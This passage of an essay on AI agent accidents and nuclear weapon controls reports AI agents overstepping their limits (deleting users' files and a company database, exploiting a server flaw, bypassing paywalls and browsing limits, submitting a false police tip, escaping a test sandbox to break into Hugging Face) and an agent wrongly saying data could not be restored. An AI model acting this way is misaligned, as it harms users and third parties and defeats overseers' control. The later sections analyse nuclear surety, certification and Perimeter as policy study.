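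The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and got it back, according to Vanlightly, who wrote about the incident on a personal website. The Stack pointed out that Replit's own introductory guide described the rollback feature. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes the response of Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, to the deletion: "Unacceptable and should never be possible." A few days later, Vanlightly came across a similar case: a Google agent had deleted the files of a user who was only playing around with it.

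By 2026 many more people were running agents on their own computers, and the accidents continued. In August a Claude agent deleted a developer's 700-gigabyte home directory during a test of safeguards against deletion, according to *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* (Tom's Hardware). An automatic safety feature had switched the work to an older model, which may have contributed. The same month another Claude agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary copy during a routine backup and deleted it. Tom's Hardware quotes its response as "Sorry, typo". In September a developer reportedly lost 48,000 files in 103 seconds (TechRadar, *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*).

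These agents did not have to break into anything. A program that someone starts on a personal computer can normally do whatever that person can do, including deleting files, unless a sandbox confines it to part of the machine. Wide permissions are more convenient, because setting up a sandbox takes effort and an agent that has to ask before every command saves its owner much less time.

OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, can run with loose limits on its access. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026) summarises a test by Parvez Mohammed, who ran the agent on a home computer with a small AI model. The agent refused one request to create a file outside its assigned folder, but it could read, change and delete other files there and run commands on the machine. OpenClaw's own security check had warned that sandboxing was off. One person's test of one set-up can't show how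 most owners configure theirs. But employees bring such tools to work, and *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (Perry, 2026) treats the tools' access as a problem for employers too.

### Anthropic's models on real websites

Specialists have had similar accidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes what its Claude models did on other people's websites during testing and everyday work. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got round restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web-browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

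The best-documented case began with an automated test in which a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it landed on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," although the page did not describe a culprit. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that they did not prohibit submitting forms.

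The website marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the event, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. In a case that seems to belong with the restricted data, Claude obtained a token to query a dashboard of Georgia vote counts that normally requires a fee. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* that Claude neither read nor altered any voter's registration record.

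Anthropic is a business and tests its models partly to sell them, so profit had some part in this experiment. But it had nothing to gain from a false murder tip, and apparently nobody there had decided to connect a model to a police department. It happened because the test used randomly chosen pages and the instructions had a gap. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", its name for a model's tendency to work around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given. The police form fits that description poorly, because the model seems to have done roughly what it was told to do in the test.

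Other accidents took Anthropic even longer to find. In July it searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The search missed a fourth, from January, which staff found only in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in all four, Claude was falsely told it was in a simulation with no internet connection. One outside partner had built all the tests, and a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

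Anthropic has since introduced a filter, described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that monitors for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly getting online, blocks the action and alerts a person. The filter would probably not have stopped the police tip, because the model in that test was supposed to be online. After the October findings, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the company is also changing how it trains its models.

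### From small accidents to large ones

Nobody is known to have been hurt in these cases, and no agent gained access to a nuclear weapon, a reactor or anything comparable. Whether that is reassuring depends on what limited the harm.

Part of the answer is that people could undo the damage. Lemkin restored his database, and a false tip in a spam folder wastes a few minutes of police time. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is milder when an act is reversible, and most of these were, at least for anyone with a backup. An operator who blacks out a city can restore the power but cannot revive patients who died when their ventilators failed.

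Limited access also helped limit the damage. The agents that deleted files destroyed only what their users could have deleted by hand. Because these were blunders, a more capable model with the same permissions might well have done less harm, but an equally error-prone agent with permission to open circuit breakers could have done far more. For accidents of this kind, the cases support the view that it matters a great deal who can connect an agent to which systems. ChaosGPT is weaker evidence because it lacked both ability and access, and we can't tell from its failure whether either lack alone would have stopped it.

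Even very unlikely accidents can happen when the number of attempts is large. After the fourth break-in, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million records of its models at work and found no others as serious. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, far below the 0.1 per cent in the earlier example. This rate is a poor guide to the risk elsewhere, because many of those runs may have had no route to the internet and the four break-ins shared a single cause. But the break-ins do suggest that a company running agents on this scale can't assume an accident won't happen just because it is unlikely in any one run.

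Limits on access can become less reliable as AI models become more capable. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment and had then broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI (Fortune, 2026). In the formula, *N* is the number of people who can reach a system. An agent that can break in adds everyone who has the agent and is careless enough to let it try. This is one reason for developers to restrict the release of their most capable models. It also means that today's count of people with access may be too low in a few years.

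It is uncertain how far this extends to critical systems. The Claude models in the four break-ins ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, so an ordinary customer's agent should be harder to misuse in this way. Hugging Face operates online, so a break-in there is weak evidence about systems that their owners keep offline.

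## How access to nuclear weapons is restricted

An AI agent on somebody's laptop can do nearly anything its owner can do, but hardly anyone can do anything alone with a nuclear weapon. The United States has worked to keep it that way since the 1940s. American officials use the term "nuclear surety" for the combined safety, security and control of these weapons. Many of the rules are public, so readers can check which acts each one prevents and whether it would also stop somebody from adding AI.

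### The four standards

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (Directive 3150.02, 2013) sets four standards. A weapon must not produce a nuclear explosion in an accident or when an aircraft crew jettisons it. Nobody may deliberately arm, launch or release one except on a war order or at the direction of "competent authority". Accidental arming, launch or release must be prevented in normal conditions and in any credible abnormal ones. Weapons must also be secure against theft, sabotage and unauthorised access.

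The directive defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, which doesn't guarantee that the event won't happen. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) governs the agency that builds the warheads. It allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a premature nuclear detonation over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and at most a one-in-a-million chance in each credible accident. When staff work on a weapon, two independent safeguards must each be able to interrupt any credible chain of events that leads to an unintended detonation, in case the other fails.

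None of the four standards bans AI. An AI system that could arm a weapon by mistake would violate the standard on inadvertent use. But if an AI system gave the president a false picture of a crisis and he ordered a launch, the launch would violate no standard, because competent authority gave the order.

### Always and never

The armed forces want a nuclear weapon to always detonate on its target when the president authorises it and never in any other circumstances. Insiders call this the always/never rule, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official handbook. The two requirements can conflict. For example, a coded lock that stops a rogue crew also stops a loyal crew whose commanders died before they could send the code. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety* (2020) describes the same conflict as a "usability paradox". In its account, an enemy has to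 believe that the weapons are ready for rapid use, yet no individual or mechanical fault should be able to set one off.

*Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a history of civilian control over American nuclear weapons by the political scientist Peter Feaver, examines this conflict. Military officers, who would have to fight the war, tend to worry more about "always", while civilian leaders tend to worry more about "never". Feaver distinguishes assertive control, in which civilians withhold the physical means of using the weapons from the military, from delegative control, in which they hand over the weapons and trust officers to follow instructions. The United States has tried both. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, held the first warheads, but during the 1950s the armed forces took custody of most of the stockpile because bombers that had to leave within minutes could not wait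 for civilians to deliver the bombs. In 1962 President Kennedy restored some assertive control by ordering coded locks for American weapons in Europe.

AI could appeal both to military officers, who might want it to keep communications working under attack, and to civilian officials, who might want it to detect forged orders.

### Coded locks

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed until someone enters the authorised code. It is meant to stop a thief, a terrorist or a crew acting without orders. According to the Department of Defense, the crews of land-based missiles, submarines and strategic bombers also need a code from outside before they can use their weapons. Some weapons also have a device that detects tampering and automatically destroys critical components. Not every weapon has all of these features, according to the department's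 handbook.

Inside a modern warhead, two switches called stronglinks isolate the firing system from electrical energy. One lets energy through only after it receives a signal that shows human intent. The weapon can't store that signal, so an operator has to enter it when the weapon is ready for use. The equipment turns the entry into a pattern of long and short pulses, and any other pattern makes the switch lock in a safe position. The other stronglink usually lets energy through only after the warhead senses that it is following the expected flight path.

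Like a thief, an AI system wired to such a weapon could not arm it without the codes, however capable the system was. But the lock checks only the code, so if a government gave a program the codes, the lock would open for the program as it does for a person. The lock also has no effect on AI used in a radar station or a planning office.

### Two people

Under the two-person rule, at least two cleared and screened people must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Both must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The Department of Defense directive bars people who have access to secret information about how to defeat a weapon's protections from serving on a two-person team that could get access to a weapon.

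The two-person rule would stop a technician working alone from installing unapproved software on a weapon, but it wouldn't stop two technicians from installing software on their commander's orders. An AI system can't count as one of the pair, since each member has to pass a screening programme for people.

When two people must agree to act, the chance that both wrongly go ahead is one in a million only if each has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so and they decide independently. Requiring a second person also makes it less likely that a valid order will be carried out. If each person would carry out a valid order 99 per cent of the time, the pair would do so only 98 per cent of the time.

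Now suppose that on one occasion in 10,000 the same forged order reaches both people, and each has a 90 per cent chance of believing it. On all other occasions they behave as before. The chance that both wrongly go ahead is

0.9999 × 0.001² + 0.0001 × 0.9² ≈ 0.000082,

or about 1 in 12,000. That is 82 times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the forged order. A third person would barely help. With three people, the chance is still about 1 in 13,700, whereas three independent people would have brought it down to one in a billion.

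Shared training and shared data have the same effect. Two people who learned the same wrong procedure from the same instructor won't correct each other, and an error in an AI-generated summary will mislead both officers if they each check a decision against it. AI could therefore weaken the two-person rule even if everyone continues to follow it.

### Screened people

Anyone with unescorted access to nuclear weapons must belong to a reliability programme. According to the Department of Defense, candidates undergo a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a review of their personnel file, a check of their professional qualifications and an interview before they join. Supervisors continue to evaluate members and remove those who no longer meet the standard.

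This screening is meant to keep out people who are disloyal, unstable or incompetent, and it would probably have excluded whoever started ChaosGPT. In the unilateralist's formula, it lowers both *N*, the number of people who could act, and *p*, the chance that any one of them does.

Screening is much less useful against an honest mistake. A loyal, sober and well-qualified engineer may believe that AI would make the weapons safer, and a medical evaluation would not reveal whether the engineer is right. Nor can anyone screen an AI model this way, so its fitness has to be judged through certification, the control that bears most directly on AI.

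### Only certified equipment

The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020, last revised March 2026) allows only certified items in nuclear operations. Procedures, software, buildings, people and whole units all need certification, as do the hoists and lightning protection in weapons storage buildings.

Certification has two parts. The first covers the design: engineers must show that an item is compatible with the weapon and meets the nuclear safety criteria, and officials must approve the safety rules and technical instructions for using it. In the second, the command that will use the item trains and screens a unit's personnel and inspects the unit. An official list records every certified item except procedures. A missile officer who connected a chatbot to a launch console would break these rules even if the chatbot made no errors, so certification is a strong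 barrier to the kind of careless experiment that has deleted people's files.

The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, revised 2022) sets out the detailed rules for software. It covers any software that handles data used to target, arm, launch or release a nuclear weapon, to authorise or monitor its use, or to make it safe. The strictest rules apply to "nuclear critical software", which could create or alter a critical signal, such as the command to launch, or block the command that makes a weapon safe.

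An organisation independent of the developer has to verify this software. The verifiers can't belong to the same company, and the developer may not hire them for the same work for at least three years after they leave. They read the source code, assemble their own tools and keep their test methods secret from the developer. In the most demanding form of review, they also assume that somebody may have sabotaged the program and look for signs of sabotage. At the end, they should compile the code themselves and compare the result bit for bit with the developer's version. The tools that translate source code into machine code have to be acquired through "blind buys" or similar arrangements, so that the toolmaker doesn't know they will be used for a nuclear weapon.

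Knight Capital would have broken two of the manual's rules. The manual prohibits unused code, and Knight's losses came from code it had stopped using nine years earlier. The manual also requires proof that deployed software is identical to the certified version, which would have exposed the server Knight's technician missed.

### Whether a neural network could pass

Most current AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on large sets of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. A neural network would easily meet some of the Air Force's software rules but barely meet others.

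The program that runs a neural network can be short, and a developer could write it in C, one of the three languages the Department of the Air Force recommends. The software must not be able to modify its own instructions. A network with frozen weights could comply, but one that kept learning in service would soon differ from the version officials certified. Software that cancels a launch command or makes a weapon safe must also avoid random execution. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, but developers can turn this randomness off.

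The greatest difficulty is that verifiers have to understand what they are certifying. All source code, including code generated by another program, should be easy to understand and audit. The manual counts data files that affect a weapon's operation as software, so a neural network's weights would presumably count too, but nobody can read a billion weights and predict what the network will do. In the most demanding review, the verifiers must also establish that the system performs its authorised functions "and nothing else", and there is no known way to do that for a large network.

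Exhaustive testing might avoid the problem for a very small network. The manual already allows it in one case, for software that moves data around a memory chip to spread the wear, if engineers can test every possible combination of addresses. A network with ten on-off inputs has only 1,024 possible inputs, which a computer could try in an instant. But a black-and-white image 32 pixels square has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible versions, a number with 309 digits.

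Commercial models face another obstacle. Developers may use off-the-shelf or open-source software only if the source code is available and they have fully reviewed it. This rules out models that companies keep secret, and publishing a model's weights would not satisfy the requirement for a full review.

None of this stops an AI model from writing nuclear software. If a model produces ordinary C that people can read, the verifiers can check it like any other code. Their search for sabotage may matter more, though, because they can't inspect the workings of the model that wrote it.

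### Machines may stop a weapon but not start one

Critical signals must begin with what the manual calls human intent, a deliberate act by an authorised person. Before the final launch or release, the software must receive two distinct confirmations that nobody could give by accident. It may then send the last signal itself. A single human action is enough to cancel the launch or release.

Automation has more freedom to make a weapon safe than to arm it. If the software detects a failure that could affect a critical signal, it must try to make the weapon safe without waiting for a person. The Department of the Air Force also tells designers to avoid any system that takes a dangerous step unless a person intervenes, such as one that prepares a weapon for arming unless an operator flips a switch. This is stricter than arrangements for automated weapons that act by default unless a person vetoes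 the action within a few seconds.

This asymmetry depends on a wrong "stop" being the safer error, as it plainly is for a missile in its silo on an ordinary day. But if an AI safety monitor wrongly disabled a hundred missiles during an attack, a commander who cares about "always" would consider that a disaster too, at least for deterrence.

### Ways around certification

Advisory AI can influence a nuclear strike without being built into certified software. Aircraft mission-planning software doesn't need nuclear safety design certification because the Department of the Air Force reasons that the operator establishes human intent by entering the targeting data into the weapon system. If an AI system chose the route and aim point and a tired navigator typed in the coordinates, the certified software would treat them as the navigator's intention, since it cannot detect whether the navigator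 thought about them.

The manual is stricter about a similar problem in navigation. If a weapon system uses two independent navigation sources, such as radar and an inertial system, each source may be exempt from separate verification. But the software that merges them into one position would probably need the most demanding review. An error in that software could make both sources useless at once, just as a forged order can fool both members of a pair. By the same reasoning, AI that merges warning data would need very strict review.

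Developers may update less critical software frequently, without new certification each time, if an independent reviewer agrees that it can't affect the critical software. Data may flow out of the critical software but not back in. Under these rules, an AI tool could read a weapon system's status reports, as long as its output reached the critical software only through a person. Some commercial programs in storage facilities can be exempt from the safety criteria if they have been on the market for at least five years and the facility uses them as their makers intended.

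Maintenance is an early example of AI entering by this route. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging nuclear missiles* reported that the Air Force was looking for an AI agent to gather records on the Minuteman III, its land-based missile, from about 60 disconnected systems. Earlier attempts to centralise the data had failed. The agent would at first handle only unclassified information, but might later be extended to secret material. It would have no role in launching missiles. A wrong answer about a worn part could still lead a crew to leave a fault in place, but the crew could check the answer against certified technical instructions and would usually have time to do so.

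The rules can also change. In June 2025 the Air Force held a conference to rewrite the software manual and expected to publish the new version later that year, according to Air Force Materiel Command's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025). Segura, in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*, reports that more than 80 experts from government and industry took part. The aims included keeping up with emerging technology and giving programmes more flexibility. The head of the Weapons Safety Division promised to help programmes comply "without slowing you down". This doesn't show that the Air Force intends to relax the intelligibility rule, and the new manual could instead add explicit limits on AI. But the people who have to meet the rules help to write them, and some of them will want to use AI.

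### When the controls failed

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded a B-52 with cruise missiles that were due for retirement. The missiles were supposed to carry dummy warheads, but six carried nuclear ones. The bomber stood at Minot overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require and flew to Louisiana the next day. It sat there for hours before anyone noticed the warheads, which had by then been missing for about a day and a half.

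Several groups should have checked the missiles in turn, including the crew that took them out of storage and the crew that flew them. If four checks had each independently missed the error one time in a hundred, all four would have failed together once in 100 million times. The real probability must have been far higher, because the checkers worked at the same base, had the same habits and believed that somebody earlier had already looked. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force then substantially revised its 153-page instruction on handling nuclear weapons and made one person responsible for both the munitions accounts and custody of the weapons.

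At Minot, the equipment was certified and the people were screened, yet a routine job went badly wrong. Certifying an AI tool would therefore not ensure that people used it as the rules require. However, tracking software that detected the wrong serial numbers might have caught the mistake before take-off.

The Air Force can also withdraw certification. Within a few years of the Minot flight, it suspended a munitions squadron at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico from its usual nuclear work to give the unit time to make changes, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. A nuclear commander had asked for the suspension. Few software companies have an official who can halt the use of a product after its release.

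In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear weapons to compare two theories of dangerous technology. According to the optimistic theory, organisations can make hazardous systems very reliable through training, discipline and backup safeguards. According to the pessimistic theory, systems that are complex and leave little time to recover will eventually have serious accidents whatever their managers do. Although no American weapon had ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, Sagan found so many close calls in the records that he judged the pessimistic theory the better guide.

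During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, officers in Montana were rushing the first Minuteman missiles into service and improvised their launch equipment in a way that bypassed a safeguard against unauthorised launch. The people in charge of the missiles bypassed it themselves because they suddenly had an urgent need for the missiles to be ready to launch if ordered. Leaders might be tempted to rush AI into service in the same way.

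Backup safeguards can also create dangers. In 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland, where it had been circling to confirm that an American radar base was still intact. Sagan pointed out that the bomber was an extra safeguard against misreading a loss of contact with the base. If it had hit the base, the crash might have cut off contact and looked like the start of an attack. Anyone who proposes an AI monitor as another safeguard should have to show that it won't fail in a similar way.

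The best-known story about failed controls is disputed. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had set the missiles' unlock codes to eight zeros and kept them that way until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. In a statement to Congress that became public in 2014, the Air Force denied that anyone had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair had first-hand experience, while the Air Force had the records and an interest in denying the story. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without those records. If Blair was right, the lock that civilians had wanted was installed but provided no protection. Even then, crews would have needed a valid order, and more than one officer would have had to act.

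### Controls on subordinates, not on leaders

These controls guard against thieves, spies, rogue officers, careless technicians and contractors who cut corners. They are poorly suited to stopping the president, the defence secretary or senior commanders from ordering an AI system and having it properly installed.

The surety standards allow whatever competent authority directs, and the Department of Defense directive names the president as the sole authority for using nuclear weapons. Senior officials approve the safety rules. An Air Force programme that can't comply with a software requirement can apply for a deviation. At the Department of Energy, an under secretary may approve work on a weapon that lacks the required second independent safeguard, if staff have made it adequately safe by other means. When software developers and the independent verifiers who check their work are both in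 government, the Department of the Air Force requires separate chains of management only up to the head of the major command or agency.

Exceptions of this kind are reasonable, because somebody has to be able to change the rules when the technology changes or a rule turns out to be dangerous. But they weaken the argument that only a few people could connect AI to nuclear weapons. The controls restrict those people least, and if they want AI, their subordinates have a duty to make it work.

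Certification would slow down a leader who wanted to put a neural network in the launch chain. It requires documents, money and tests, and brings in engineers who may object. The leader would have to overrule those engineers or rewrite the manual, and either would leave a record. That record would be less useful than in civilian industry, because secrecy may keep legislators and journalists from ever seeing it. Laws and public pledges on human control could also limit leaders, but only if those leaders feel bound by them.

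### Other nuclear states

Much less is public about the other eight nuclear states, but they appear to balance "always" and "never" differently. British submarine crews can launch their missiles without a code from shore, because Britain worries that an attack could destroy its leadership before anyone could send the code. The Royal Air Force armed its nuclear bombs with a key like a bicycle lock's until it retired the last of them in 1998.

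In Russia, by most accounts, missile crews need codes held higher up the chain of command. China has traditionally stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, though it now seems to keep part of its force at higher readiness. India has also relied on keeping weapon components separate. Pakistani officials describe coded locks, a version of the two-person rule and a screening programme partly based on the American one, but outsiders can't verify how well these work. Almost nothing reliable is known about how Israel and North Korea restrict access to their weapons.

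The important question for AI is how each state certifies software, and there is even less public information about that. A state that keeps its warheads and missiles apart is well protected against a program that launches by mistake, because people would first have to bring the two together. It loses that protection if it puts its missiles on alert.

### Fail-safe reviews

If leaders can change the controls, one remedy is for someone outside the chain of command to examine them periodically. A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent study of how a country's nuclear weapons and related systems might be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, led one for the United States in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for 2022.

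The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants all nuclear states to carry out new reviews that take account of AI. Earlier reviews could rest on the assumptions that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it, and that human judgement remains central to decisions. AI puts all three in doubt. The organisation also says that the people who build the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand the models. A review team would need both kinds of expert, with the security clearances to see how the systems fit together.

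Such a review could look for things that certification tends to miss because certifiers usually examine a particular weapon system. It could trace an AI-generated assessment from an intelligence office, through a planning tool, to the coordinates a navigator types in, and find out whether anyone along the way had checked it against a different source. It could also count how many supposedly independent checks depend on the same model.

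However, a review can only make recommendations, and a government that has already decided to use AI may choose the reviewers, restrict what they see and keep the report secret. A one-off review that describes a nuclear force accurately might also be wrong two years later, after contractors have replaced the models in half the force's planning tools. Congress could reduce both problems by requiring a review on a fixed schedule and whenever AI is used for a new task in nuclear operations, and by requiring that legislators with the necessary clearance receive the full findings.

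## Why a nuclear state might automate anyway

The controls on nuclear weapons bind a government's subordinates more than its leaders, so whether a state automates depends largely on what its leaders want. A leader might automate a nuclear launch out of fear that an enemy could strike first and get away with it, or to frighten a stronger opponent into backing down. No leader would make money by doing so.

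Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, asked which states would find such reasons persuasive. Their main answer was that a state would probably be more willing to accept dangerous automation the less it trusted its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. They were thinking mostly of software that follows fixed rules, because in 2019 they considered machine learning too immature to run nuclear operations without human control. The motives they describe would also apply to machine learning.

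### Fear of a first strike that works

An enemy can take away a state's second strike by destroying its weapons. It can also try a decapitation strike, which aims to kill the state's leaders or cut their communications before they can order retaliation. Intact missiles are useless if nobody is left to launch them, but a machine could launch them after everyone with authority was dead.

Suppose a government puts the chance of a decapitation strike at 2 per cent a year and believes that an automatic system would halve it by making retaliation certain. The system also has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of launching by mistake. If the government considers the two disasters equally bad, automation looks worthwhile, since it removes one percentage point of risk and adds a tenth of one. For a more secure government that puts the chance of attack at 0.01 per cent, the same system would remove 0.005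 points of risk and add 20 times as much. Neither government has counted the people in other countries who would die in an accidental war, a harm to outsiders much like those that companies ignore.

By this reasoning, the United States should be among the states least tempted to automate, because its missile submarines are very hard to find, and Horowitz and colleagues expect it to keep the systems it has. China has more reason to worry. Its officials fear that their warning systems would miss a sudden strike more than they fear a false alarm, while American officials have the opposite priority. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) describes a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which argued that AI could do harm merely by making nuclear retaliation less certain. The report's example was American technology for tracking mobile missile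 launchers, which worried both China and Russia.

Horowitz and colleagues think such fears are probably exaggerated. To disarm a rival, an attacker has to find every launcher, follow it until a weapon arrives and then destroy it. If the attacker had an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each of ten launchers, it would destroy all ten only 35 per cent of the time, and one surviving missile could destroy a city. Submarines are even harder to target. Cheap underwater drones have short-range sensors and limited batteries, and cannot easily send data through seawater. But a government that wrongly believes its forces are vulnerable can still act on that belief, for example by raising its alert level or giving more people launch authority.

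A government can prepare for decapitation without automation, for example by authorising officers in advance to retaliate if they lose contact with the leadership. According to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), American commanders had this authority from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, for use if contact failed and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. India's cabinet committee on security reviews alternative chains of command to prepare for decapitation.

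Pre-delegating launch authority gives more people the power to start a nuclear war, and some rulers trust their officers less than they would trust a machine. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few loyal people could control them all. An enemy has the most to gain from killing a dictator who alone can order a launch, but such a dictator may also be the least willing to share that authority.

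### Less time to decide

Warning times may be getting shorter. A boost-glide weapon separates from its rocket and manoeuvres towards the target, so it can get much closer before sensors detect it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), an article that otherwise plays down the danger of automated launch, estimates that such weapons leave leaders less than ten minutes to decide.

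One response is to automate the steps around the leader. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime, but both could reportedly restore the wartime targets in about ten seconds. From 1968, an American network could keep sending the launch message after an enemy had destroyed the command centres, as long as a person had already started it. Such automation gives a leader more of the available time to think, but it also removes steps at which somebody might catch a mistake. Russian missiles reportedly revert to their wartime targets if launched without a flight plan, so even an accidental launch could hit an American city.

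The other response is to remove the leader from the process. That should appeal most to a state whose missiles would not survive an attack and whose enemies can base missiles nearby. A government with missiles safely at sea can wait to see whether the warning was real.

Conventional war could create the same pressure. If AI-controlled weapons fight faster than people can follow, a government might fear losing a war before it realized it was losing. Horowitz and colleagues warn that such a government might automate part of its launch process, delegate authority to field commanders or plan to use nuclear weapons first.

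### Conventional weakness

States that expect to lose a conventional war rely more on nuclear weapons. The United States did this in the 1950s, when the Soviet bloc had larger armies in Europe. Russia now has weaker conventional forces than the United States, and Pakistan has indicated that it might use nuclear weapons in a limited way to end a war it was losing. AI could make such states feel even weaker if their rivals adopt it faster. It could also help them catch up, because most of the technology comes from commercial companies and spreads quickly.

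Worries about American military superiority have already helped produce a more automated weapon. Vladimir Putin presented Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, as an answer to American missile defences. At its reported top speed of 70 knots, it would need more than two days to reach New York from the Barents Sea. If Russia could not recall it, the weapon might arrive after the two governments had agreed to stop fighting. Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that Poseidon can choose its own target.

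Uncrewed aircraft might also attract a state that feared losing its bombers on the ground, because they can stay in the air longer. Pilots of the American B-2 have flown missions of at most 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft have stayed up for 80. In 2012 a Russian air force general said his country could have an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. American generals have been much less enthusiastic. "I like the man in the loop," the head of Air Force Global Strike Command said in 2016 of plans for the new B-21 bomber. The United States had lost a stealth drone in Iran in 2011, and the loss would have been far worse if the drone had carried a nuclear weapon.

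### The Soviet Perimeter system

No state is known to have automated more of its retaliation than the Soviet Union did with Perimeter, often called Dead Hand. Most of what outsiders know comes from interviews with former Soviet officers and designers, who disagree about important details.

As Horowitz and colleagues reconstruct it, the system was meant to stay off until a crisis. Once someone activated it, a network of sensors watched Soviet territory for the light, radiation, ground tremors and pressure of a nuclear explosion. If they detected one, the system checked its communications with the General Staff, the highest military body. It then waited for a fixed period, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour. If no order to halt arrived, it transferred launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker, bypassing the usual chain of command. The officers were to launch rockets carrying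 radio transmitters. As the rockets flew across the country, they would send launch codes to the missiles in their silos below.

People have a smaller role in Blair's account, which he based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system and with American officials. The General Staff activated a radio station by sending it part of the codes that unlocked the missiles. A small team at the station carried out "certain mechanical procedures", and everything else was automatic. If the equipment detected nearby explosions and a break in communications, it would assemble a launch order and transmit it through a buried antenna to rocket sites up to 600 miles away. The rockets would then launch automatically and, during a flight of about 30 minutes, send the order directly to the nuclear missiles, which would launch without any action by their crews.

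American intelligence tracked a test of the system on 13 November 1984, though it looked unremarkable at the time. A communications rocket launched from the Kapustin Yar test site and flew within radio range of missile bases in Kazakhstan. It relayed the launch order to an SS-18, a large intercontinental missile, which flew from its silo to a test area in Kamchatka. The two launches were 40 minutes apart.

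So people remained in the system in both versions, but how much they could decide is uncertain. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a 2009 article by Nicholas Thompson in *Wired*, describes a single man in a hidden bunker with a launch button. Some former Soviet officials have said that their country studied a dead hand but never deployed one, though they may have meant a fully automatic version.

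Even an officer with real discretion would have known little more than that his superiors had activated the system, its sensors had registered explosions and communications from Moscow had stopped. He could presumably have refused to act, and might have done so if he suspected a fault. But his training and last orders would have inclined him to act.

In the *Wired* article, Thompson recalled telling former CIA director James Woolsey about Perimeter. Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that," according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* The Soviet Union kept the system secret, which seems absurd for a deterrent, but former Soviet officers have explained that it was meant to influence their own leaders. A leader who receives an ambiguous warning may feel that he has to launch at once or lose his missiles, but he can wait if he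 knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies.

This is a serious argument for some automation, because the pressure to launch quickly makes a false alarm so dangerous. But Perimeter also created a new danger, since leaders would have switched it on when a mistake was most likely. Blair thought nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch, only that it would rise in a crisis.

Perimeter has outlived the Soviet Union. In 2009 Thompson described it as still in place but on lower alert. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* reports that Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, more recently told the newspaper *Zvezda* that it still works and has even been improved. The interviewer had asked whether Perimeter would be Russia's only hope if American missiles in Europe could arrive within two or three minutes.

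### An American proposal and a North Korean law

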